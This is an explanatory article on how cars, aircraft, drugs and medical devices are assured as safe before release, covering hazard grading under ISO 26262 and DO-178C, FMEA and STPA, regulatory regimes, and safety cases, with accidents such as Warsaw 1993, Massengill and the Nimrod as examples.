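# How cars, medical products and other safety-critical goods are assured before release, and what AI can take from them

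## What does it mean to assure a product before release?

Assuring a product means establishing justified confidence that it is acceptably safe. Makers of cars, aircraft, drugs and medical devices do most of that work before anyone depends on the product. Most software companies release early, monitor the product in use and fix problems as they appear. Artificial intelligence is now used in both kinds of product, including driverless cars and medical scanners as well as general chatbots. Engineers and lawmakers disagree about which practice AI makers should follow.

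A car's brake controller is software that sets how hard each wheel brakes. Before the first customer drives the car, the controller's developers list the ways it could fail, write down what it must do in each case, build it, and test the parts and the whole against those requirements. By contrast, the developers of a phone app that sorts holiday photographs release a new version every week, often to a small share of users first (a staged rollout), and withdraw it the same afternoon if photographs go missing.

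Engineers call the first way of working the V-model. They call the second DevOps, which is a continuous loop of building, releasing and measuring. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, covers both. It says the V-model is dominant for dangerous products partly because an error found late in design costs far more to fix than one found while engineers are still writing requirements. A late fix to the photo app costs very little.

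### What "acceptably safe" means

The brake controller is safety-critical because its failure can kill or injure people or do major damage. A hazard is a condition of a product that can lead to harm, such as brakes that apply themselves. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the two main international standards organisations, splits likelihood into three factors: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and what chance people then have of avoiding or limiting the harm. Brakes that apply themselves are the same hazard on a motorway as in a car park, but the risk is much higher on the motorway.

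No maker gets risk to zero, and the formal definition of safety does not require it. ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. They advise against using "safe" as an adjective because the public takes it as a promise of no risk, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The tolerable level of risk is therefore partly a social decision, and it changes. The National Academies committee points out that the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any passenger would now. Airline passengers have become used to very little risk. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go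 about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Designers first identify who will use the product and how, including predictable misuse. They then look for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, estimate the risk of each, and reduce it, repeating these steps until the risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC also set the order of remedies. Designers should change the design first, then add guards, and warn users last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. In many industries, each function also has an integrity level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed and tested.

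Assuring a product involves both verification and validation. Verification is checking that the product meets its written requirements, and validation is checking that it does what its users need in practice. A product can pass verification and still fail validation. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's engineering handbook, describes verification as providing objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" in its specification, and validation as checking the product in its intended environment, if possible with the people who will operate it.

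On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Two of the systems for stopping it were spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight could be disastrous, so the aircraft's automatic logic blocked both until it detected the ground. The reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, with a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition, or when wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

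The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes, so they flew faster than usual and banked into the crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Between the two touchdowns, the spoilers and reversers would not deploy, and the pilots could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

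According to the official accident report, republished by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the aircraft was serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers began to work once both landing gears were on the ground, as designed. On that evidence the logic met its requirements, but it did not help a crew stop on a wet runway after touching down on one gear, which is a failure of validation. The investigators did not use these terms. They attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who landed with too much tailwind when they could still have climbed away for another attempt, and they listed the braking logic as a design feature that limited what the crew could do. To avoid this kind of surprise, NASA advises writing a detailed account early on of how people will operate the product, and continuing to consult those people as the design changes.

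### Law, standard and certificate

The A320 at Warsaw had a valid certificate of airworthiness. To judge how much assurance such a certificate gives, one has to know what requirements it is based on and who wrote them. People often confuse three different things here.

A law binds everyone who sells the product. A technical standard is a document, usually written by a committee of experts, that sets out specific requirements, test methods or good practice, and following it is normally voluntary. A certificate is a written statement that a particular product or process meets requirements set by a law, a standard or a contract. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade makes the same distinction. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains that governments impose technical regulations, that standards are voluntary, and that "conformity assessment"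 means checking a product against either, by methods ranging from laboratory tests to the supplier's own declaration.

In practice the three depend on each other. European product law often states only the essential requirements and leaves the detail to European standards bodies. If a maker follows the resulting "harmonised" standard, its product is presumed to meet the law. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* states that makers may choose another technical solution, but EU-OSHA's *European standards* adds that they must then prove for themselves that the product complies. This can make voluntary standards hard to refuse. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes many of them, does no certification itself. ISO's *Conformity assessment* directs companies to independent certification bodies, though in some industries a law or a contract makes the certificate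 compulsory.

American car law departs from this vocabulary in two ways. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are binding, and the United States Code prohibits anyone from selling a new vehicle that fails an applicable one. American carmakers also "certify" their own vehicles, which an accreditation specialist would not call certification. IAF's *Self-certification is not a real thing*, from an international association of accreditation bodies, dismisses the term as a catchphrase with no substance. That complaint concerns ISO 9001, a quality management standard for which a certificate means that an outsider has done the checking. For cars in the United States, self-certification is a legal duty backed by penalties.

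### Four ways of controlling release

Under the American system of self-certification, a carmaker declares that its vehicle meets the rules, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks afterwards. United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) requires the maker to certify compliance on a label permanently fixed to each vehicle, and forbids it to do so if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be false or misleading in a way that matters. NHTSA has run a programme of compliance tests since 1968, but it does not approve vehicles. It said so in 1971 to a maker of tow-truck bodies that had written about "approval" of its lamp positions, and added that conformance was the maker's responsibility.

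Under European type approval, an authority must approve a representative vehicle design before any copy of it may be sold, as EUbusiness' *Car type approval* explains. So the brake controller from the start of this section needs a government's approval, as part of a car, in Germany but not in Texas. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, calls the American system "trust-but verify" and the European one "verify-but-trust". It argues that the American system can be stricter, because NHTSA may pick any new vehicle for testing and carmakers therefore build in a margin. The lobby has an interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning is plausible if NHTSA tests often enough for carmakers to worry.

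The maker of a new drug has to test it on people, because inspecting or measuring a tablet can't show whether it will help a sick person or harm one, whereas an engineer can measure a car's stopping distance on a track. The regulator then examines the results before the drug can be sold. This is approval on clinical evidence, and it requires proof that the product does some good, which the car regimes do not require. Medical devices also go through premarket review, but the evidence required varies a great deal with the device.

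The maker of the photo app needs nobody's permission to release it, and the law mostly applies afterwards, through claims for compensation. In some places and for some products, an injured person can rely on strict liability, which means they must show that a defective product harmed them but not that its maker was careless. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but the company doesn't have to show evidence of that care to anyone outside it before release.

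Lawmakers can also choose points between these four. The European Union's Decision 768/2008 lists assessment procedures, from least to most stringent, for legislators to match to the product's risk. Regulators also differ in when they get involved. The National Academies committee notes that the Federal Aviation Administration generally joins early in the development of an aircraft's safety systems, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end, when a basic design change is expensive.

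### Why the gates exist

Until 1938, American medicines also faced almost no checks before release. In 1937 the Massengill company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, and its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts that the company's laboratory checked the product's appearance, taste and fragrance. Nobody tested it for toxicity, which no law required, and 240 gallons went out across the country. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the number of deaths at 105. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power over drug safety. It could seize the bottles only because the product was sold as an "elixir", a name reserved for products containing alcohol, and contained none. In 1938 Congress required makers to prove a new drug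 safe before release.

The reform bill had already been stalled in Congress for five years when the poisonings reshaped its drug provisions and pushed it through, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, played a similar part in the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. According to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*, these required substantial evidence that a drug works, in addition to the existing proof of safety. In 1966, after years of rising road deaths, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act introduced binding federal standards for cars and made manufacturers responsible for certifying that their cars met them.

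### What waiting costs and what it buys

An extra month of testing lets the maker remove whatever faults the tests find. But would-be users go without the product's benefits for that month, and the maker loses a month of lessons from real use, some of which no test track or laboratory can supply. Releasing early brings the benefits and lessons sooner, but exposes people to faults that nobody yet knows about. The National Academies committee describes the same tension in terms of tolerable risk, saying that society harms safety if it sets the level too high and innovation if it sets the level too low.

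The harm from an unknown fault is roughly the number of uses per day, times the chance of harm per use, times the severity of each harm, times the number of days until someone finds and removes the fault. Suppose a product is used two million times a day and has a fault that injures someone once in a million uses. Two people are hurt if the maker finds and removes the fault within a day, and about 180 if that takes three months.

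Weekly releases are reasonable for the photo app because its crashes show up in the company's measurements within minutes. Massengill had shipped its elixir by September 1937, and the first reports of deaths came in October. Thalidomide's harm took even longer to appear, because the injury became visible only at birth, months after the mother had taken the drug. When harm takes that long to appear, a maker that releases early learns little until many more people have been exposed.

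Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. Losing a photograph is less severe than losing a life, but it may also be reversible, if there is a backup. Releasing a product can be reversible too. A company can withdraw an app version from its servers in an hour, whereas the FDA had to track down the elixir bottle by bottle. Quick withdrawal limits the number of victims but doesn't help the people already hurt, so being able to send a car new software overnight does not by itself justify trying out unproven brakes on the road.

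The balance also depends on whether the people exposed agreed to the risk. The Wright brothers knowingly risked mostly their own lives. A volunteer in a drug trial agrees after hearing what might go wrong, and a dying patient may reasonably accept a treatment that a healthy person should refuse. A pedestrian in front of a car with a faulty brake controller has not agreed to the risk, even if the driver has.

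For this reason, the National Academies committee wants groups that deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems to have something like the ethics boards that review experiments on human subjects. It also wants regulators to move away from investigating safety after accidents and to expect makers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use. The word "broad" leaves room for a limited release under supervision, where a maker can learn from real use while few people are exposed.

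## How do engineers decide how much proof each hazard needs?

A modern car can fail in thousands of ways, and no maker can study all of them with the same care. Engineers therefore do a hazard analysis early in development, when they have little more than a description of the product. They list what could go wrong, rank each hazard by risk, and use the ranking to decide how rigorous the later design and testing must be. Carmakers do this under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

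### From a function to a test

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) worked through the first phase of ISO 26262 for an ordinary brake system in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, which was research for NHTSA. They first described what the system does, defined its boundary and listed their assumptions, such as that the driver is competent. The system included antilock brakes and stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

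Next the analysts listed malfunctions by applying seven prompts to every function: loss of the function, too much of it, too little, intermittent, in the wrong direction, not requested, and locked. For example, applying "not requested" to "raise the brake pressure" gives a car that brakes by itself. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which brings together this study and three others, lists the prompts.

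Becker and colleagues traced each malfunction to harm by writing out 201 driving situations, which combined speed, road surface, bends, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. For each situation, they worked out what crash might follow and ranked the risk. They ended with nine hazards at the level of the whole car.

Engineers then turn each hazard into a safety goal, which specifies a result but not the technology for achieving it. For the car that brakes by itself, the goal is to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. The maker must still decide how much deceleration counts, and some use a threshold of 0.2 g, or about 2 metres per second squared. The team used eight such goals to derive 198 requirements for the control module, sensors, wiring and other parts. Many concern detecting a fault and moving to a "safe state". After a fault in the brake electronics, for example,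 the system might limit how hard the electronics can brake, or switch off adaptive cruise control while keeping the core functions.

Finally, the team proposed tests. In one, a car travels at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic and the driver brakes lightly. Engineers then inject a fault, such as a false command from the control module, a short circuit or a burst of electromagnetic interference. The car should brake as much as the driver intended, enter a safe state and warn the driver. The team labeled each injected fault with the number of the matching cause in the hazard analysis, so a reviewer can trace a test back to its hazard or look for causes that no test covers.

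### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 ranks a hazard on three scales.

| Number | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
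| 4 | (not used) | High probability | (not used) |

The three numbers together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard has a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL. Engineers label it QM, for "quality management", meaning the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

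Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault happens. The analysts assume that the fault has occurred and grade what follows. A hazard that could kill may therefore still be rated QM if the situation is uncommon and drivers can easily cope (S3, E2 and C1 add up to 6). Becker and colleagues point out that this rating does not make the hazard any less severe.

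A car's brakes might come on hard at 120 km/h on a busy motorway although nobody has touched the pedal. A high-speed collision from behind could kill, so severity is S3. Drivers spend a lot of time on busy fast roads, so exposure is E4, which the team gave to situations that may take up more than a tenth of driving time. The driver cannot release a pedal they are not pressing, and the driver behind has at most a second or two to react, so controllability is C3. The total is 10, which gives grade D, the same grade Becker and colleagues gave unintended deceleration. If the fault mattered only on icy roads, which they put at E1, the total would be 7 and the grade A. But each hazard keeps the worst grade it gets in any situation, so this one is graded D.

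Removing the driver doesn't change that grade, because the driver could do nothing anyway, but it matters for faults that a driver can correct. Suppose the brakes only drag, and an attentive driver can overcome the drag by pressing the accelerator. If the engineers still rate the possible crash S3 and the situation E4, but rate controllability C1, the total is 8 and the grade is B. In a car with no pedals, the same fault is rated C3 and the grade rises to D.

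Brewer and colleagues found this jump in lane centring, a feature that steers to keep a car in its lane. They graded an unexpected shutdown of the feature B with an attentive driver, and D with an inattentive one or at the higher levels of automation, where the car does the driving. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability when a car drives itself, so they assumed the worst value. That is cautious, since people in other cars might still react, but studies they cite support caution. In those studies, distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and perhaps 10 seconds to bring their attention back to the road. Without an attentive driver, the car also can't use its simplest safe state, which is to switch the feature off and hand back control, so it needs a backup that can keep steering.

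The grade applies to a function in its setting, so engineers cannot simply copy it to another system. The same unintended swerve is grade B when the brakes cause it, because the driver can still steer, and D when the steering causes it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives typical grades of D for accidental airbag deployment, B for failed brake lights and A for the loss of both rear lights. The grade then determines which analysis methods and management practices ISO 26262 recommends or requires (*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

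All of this depends on judgement. Two of Becker's analysts gave different controllability values to a car accelerating by itself round a bend in heavy traffic, and the team never agreed on that hazard's grade. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), from the engineers' professional body SAE, gives a method and example results for systems that control a car's motion. These should reduce such differences.

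In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial cases of unintended acceleration. Two expert reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The researchers then gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for the final grade was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When told to reason step by step, the models dismissed as QM 41% of the hazards that engineers had graded A, B or C, compared with 15% without that instruction. The main source of error in the models' risk grading was controllability, which was also what Becker's analysts had disagreed about.

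### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers also rank failures by their effects, but they attach probability limits to the ranks. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classes failure conditions as having no safety effect or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure condition would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability must be around one in a billion per flight hour or lower. The limits are one in 10 million for a hazardous condition and one in 100,000 for a major one.

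The figure of one in a billion hours therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, such as the loss of all control over pitch, and not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from an objective of less than one fatal accident in 10 million hours from all the aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause such an accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

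A second rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. Two hydraulic pumps that depend on one power supply may fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance of losing both. The FAA treats its numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable.

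Software fits this scheme badly. Engineers can use records of many similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will wear out, but a software error is in the code from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs. Two computers running identical code will fail together, so a spare doesn't protect against the error. Makers also can't run the program long enough before release to observe a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The FAA and manufacturers instead rely on "development assurance", which means controlling and checking the development process closely enough to be confident that they have found and corrected the errors. The grade determines how much checking they must do.

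### The levels for aircraft software

The main standard for this in aircraft software is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. Its first version appeared in 1982 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). The 1992 revision expanded the set of levels, which depend on the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft. The figures below are from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, and the coverage rules are from its *DO-178C Guidance*.

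| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | As level B, plus every condition within each decision, and a check of the compiled program against the source |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | As level C, plus every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | As level D, plus abnormal inputs, links between components and every statement |
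| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | Every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

An objective is something the developer must achieve and be able to show, such as adequate planning or code that matches its requirements. Ansys, another supplier of engineering software, explains that "with independence" means someone who did not produce the item must check it. The number of objectives rises most from level D to level C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks on 12 more objectives and much more thorough testing.

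The coverage rules measure how much of the code the tests exercise. LDRA, also a tool maker, defines statement coverage as running every executable statement, and decision coverage as making every decision come out both true and false. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the A320's thrust reversers at Warsaw needed both landing gears compressed. Two tests would satisfy decision coverage, one with both gears compressed and one with neither. Level A requires three: both compressed, only the left, and only the right.

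The logic at Warsaw worked as designed and would have passed all three tests. Coverage can't show that a requirement is wrong. Holloway and Graydon, who set out the reasoning behind DO-178C as an explicit argument, observed that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements given to the software team.

The standard does make it hard for a requirement to get lost before it reaches the code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how, at level A, developers must link every system requirement to detailed software requirements, source code and tests, and link each of those back to the system requirement. Code that no requirement explains counts against the applicant even if it works correctly, because nobody has analysed what it might do.

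Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading much as its designers had specified.

### Medical devices

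Makers of medical devices use two standards together. ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole device. The maker follows the usual cycle of finding, estimating and reducing risks, and keeps collecting information after the device is sold. It must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard gives no numerical limit such as one in a billion.

IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, sorts the software into three classes, lettered in the opposite order from those for aircraft software. A software failure could contribute to death or serious injury in class C and to a lesser injury in class B, while in class A it would create no unacceptable risk. The maker assumes that the software will fail, rather than estimating how likely that is, and then considers whether something outside the software would prevent the harm. An infusion pump whose program could deliver a fatal dose is in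 class C, but a separate mechanical limiter on the flow might justify a lower class.

Class B requires a documented software architecture and checks on individual units of code, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. The standard has no table of coverage percentages like the one in DO-178C, so two makers of class C software may test to quite different depths. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on their own judgment to decide whether a maker's testing suits the device.

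### Broken parts and unsafe interactions

A grade is only useful if engineers have found the hazard and its causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. For each part or function, engineers list the ways it could fail, along with the effects and possible causes of each failure. One entry in the brake study is the control module commanding too much pressure at the rear wheels. Its possible causes include a short circuit and corrupted software settings.

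To build a fault tree, engineers start with an unwanted event, such as the loss of all braking, and work down to its possible causes. They join causes with "or" if any one is enough, and with "and" if several must occur together. If two independent sensors each fail once in 10,000 hours and both must fail for the event to happen, the chance in any given hour is one in 100 million. If the sensors share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the event is 100 times more likely to come from a supply failure than from both sensors failing independently.

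Both methods are good at finding broken parts. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the controllers, the things they control, and the commands and feedback between them. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short. Then they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

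Antilock brakes release pressure on a skidding wheel so that it can turn again, and then have to restore it. One dangerous command in the brake study is to keep releasing the pressure after the wheel has regained its grip. This can happen even when the wheel-speed sensor works and the control module runs as written, because the sensor's messages have low priority on the car's shared network. If a new reading arrives late, the module repeats its last command and the wheel keeps losing braking force. Engineers who only list broken parts could easily miss this hazard, because no part has to break for it to occur.

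Becker and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to the same brake system, which allows a rough comparison. With FMEA they identified 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults. With STPA they identified 159 unsafe commands and 722 causes, of which 362 were outside disturbances or interactions with other parts of the car. STPA covered more outside the brake system, but the totals are a poor measure of how much better it was, because the two methods divide up causes differently and a longer list takes longer to check. The team used both sets of results to write its requirements.

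In the lane-centring study, which also used STPA, one of the hazards was confusion over whether the driver or the system was steering. The driver might believe the feature was on when it had just switched off, or the feature might hand back control too quickly. These hazards matter more as cars take over more of the driving, because engineers then have to analyse the behaviour of the driver and the car together.

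### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards that come from malfunctions. If a camera on the same busy motorway mistakes an overhead sign for a stopped lorry and the car brakes hard, the driver behind faces the same hazard as before, but nothing has malfunctioned. The camera has no fault, the software is running as written, and the brakes deliver the deceleration requested. Becker and colleagues left mistaken requests from other systems out of their study, so none of their fault-injection tests would catch this.

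ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for limitations in the design and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun, spray or an unusual vehicle. They also consider foreseeable misuse, including a driver who stops watching the road because the system seems reliable. They can then improve the sensor, restrict where the feature operates, or have the car check the camera's output against a second kind of sensor before braking.

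According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. Severity and controllability carry over well, since a collision caused by unwanted braking is just as bad whatever triggered the braking. Exposure is much harder to estimate, because engineers would have to know how often the car will meet scenes that its camera misreads, including some that nobody has thought of. The maker therefore sets a limit on the remaining risk, such as a maximum rate of unwanted hard braking, and searches for unknown scenes through driving and simulation until it has evidence that the car stays within the limit.

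## What is a safety case, and does writing one make a product safer?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. By this stage a maker has a list of hazards, a set of requirements and many test results, but an outsider could read all of it and still not know why the maker thinks the product is acceptably safe. The safety case sets out that reasoning. ISO 26262 requires one for the electronics in cars, and British regulators require them for nuclear plants and oil platforms.

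### A safety case in six lines

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something people can check, such as a test result or a maintenance record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge between the two. The people writing a safety case also state the context (who will use the product and where) and their assumptions, which they rely on without proving.

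Suppose an infusion pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein, and doctors judge that adults on the ward can tolerate up to 10 milligrams an hour. A very short safety case, with invented figures, might read:

1. Main claim: the pump is acceptably safe for giving this painkiller to adults on a hospital ward.
2. Context: trained nurses set up the pump, and the drug comes in bags of 1 milligram per millilitre.
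3. Argument: the hazard analysis found only one way for the pump to kill a patient, which is an overdose, so the pump is acceptably safe if it cannot deliver one.
4. Supporting claim: even if the software fails, a mechanical limiter holds the flow to 10 millilitres, and so 10 milligrams, an hour.
5. Evidence: engineers made the software demand maximum flow in 200 tests, and the flow never went above the limit.
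6. Assumption: the nurse has loaded the right bag.

A doubter would probably start with line 6. If the hospital also stocks bags of 5 milligrams per millilitre and a nurse loads one by mistake, the limiter still holds the flow to 10 millilitres an hour, but the patient gets 50 milligrams. The test results in line 5 would still be correct, but they are weaker evidence if the engineers tested only new limiters, because cleaning and wear may change how well a limiter works. Line 3 holds only if the hazard analysis found every hazard. A pump can also kill by pushing air into the vein, and none of the other lines deals with that.

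The maker could add a barcode reader that rejects the wrong bag, test limiters after three years of use, or narrow the claim to wards that stock only one strength. Any of these would protect patients better than another 200 tests on new limiters.

Real safety cases are much longer. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and found that petrochemical safety cases often run to several hundred pages. Kelly (2003) says that people who write safety cases often explain their arguments badly, and recommends drawing the arguments as a diagram in a format called Goal Structuring Notation.

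### From Windscale to the railways

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, an Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced licences for nuclear sites and required operators to produce a safety case.

Other industries followed after accidents of their own. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases, and regulations made them compulsory offshore in 1992. After November 1995, an installation could legally operate only if the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The railways followed in 1994, after a fire at King's Cross station and a crash at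 Clapham. The government was also privatising the railways and splitting them among many companies, which made it harder to see who was responsible for what. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

These industries already had safety standards. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, says the industries lacked a systematic look at safety as a whole and a way of communicating it to a regulator. Cullen thought the main purpose of a safety case was to assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and that assuring the regulator was secondary.

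### Goals and rules

When a regulator sets a checklist of rules, it decides how to control each hazard and the operator complies. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, by Penny, Eaton and colleagues, compares two rules for a cliff path. The first requires a metre-high rail at the edge, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. The second requires the owner to prevent people from falling off the edge. The owner might build a wall or close the path, but has to show that the choice works, and the inspector has to judge whether it does.

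Goals suit products that differ a lot or change quickly. Wilkinson points out in *Review of Leveson Paper* that offshore installations range from floating drilling rigs to fixed steel platforms, and that rule-writers could never have kept up with the technology. Britain still uses both kinds of rule offshore, as Cullen recommended. British operators also have a legal test for "acceptably safe", which is that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means reducing them until any further step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

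A product can be very safe without a safety case. Sujan and colleagues note that airliners do not need one to be certified, and commercial aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

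The aircraft had a safety case. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the case existed. In a speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

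*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the document was "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He found a similar fault in military safety cases generally, whose authors argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking how a hazard might make it unsafe. Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and people had come to treat the leaks as normal.

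Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with a major role for crews and mechanics. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. That December, Haddon-Cave said the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. But the new name did not last. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases.

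### Arguing towards a chosen answer

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the problem is more fundamental than bad practice. She advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy. After studying them, she argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) against basing American regulation on them. In a 2014 message to a mailing list, she put confirmation bias first among her reasons and said most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

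Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that the pump is safe will run the 200 tests, while one asked to work out how it could kill someone is more likely to ask about the bags. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Cost pressure makes the bias worse. Kelly warns of the "apologetic" safety case, whose authors explain away a known fault because a redesign would cost too much.

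Wilkinson, who worked on the offshore regime at HSE, replies that the remedy is a regulator able to challenge each case. HSE's records partly support him. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Operators responded by installing new equipment and improving the fire protection on escape routes, among other changes.

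But the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. An assessor also needs enough time, knowledge of how people use the product, and the power to refuse. A former railway inspector told Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Sujan and colleagues add that many regulators are understaffed and that many industries have no clear criteria for accepting a case.

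Reviewers can also write down the case against the product. Under line 4 of the pump example, a reviewer would add that the patient gets 50 milligrams an hour if a nurse loads a bag of stronger solution, and the maker would have to answer in writing. This makes it harder to leave out awkward evidence, provided the reviewer really wants to find it.

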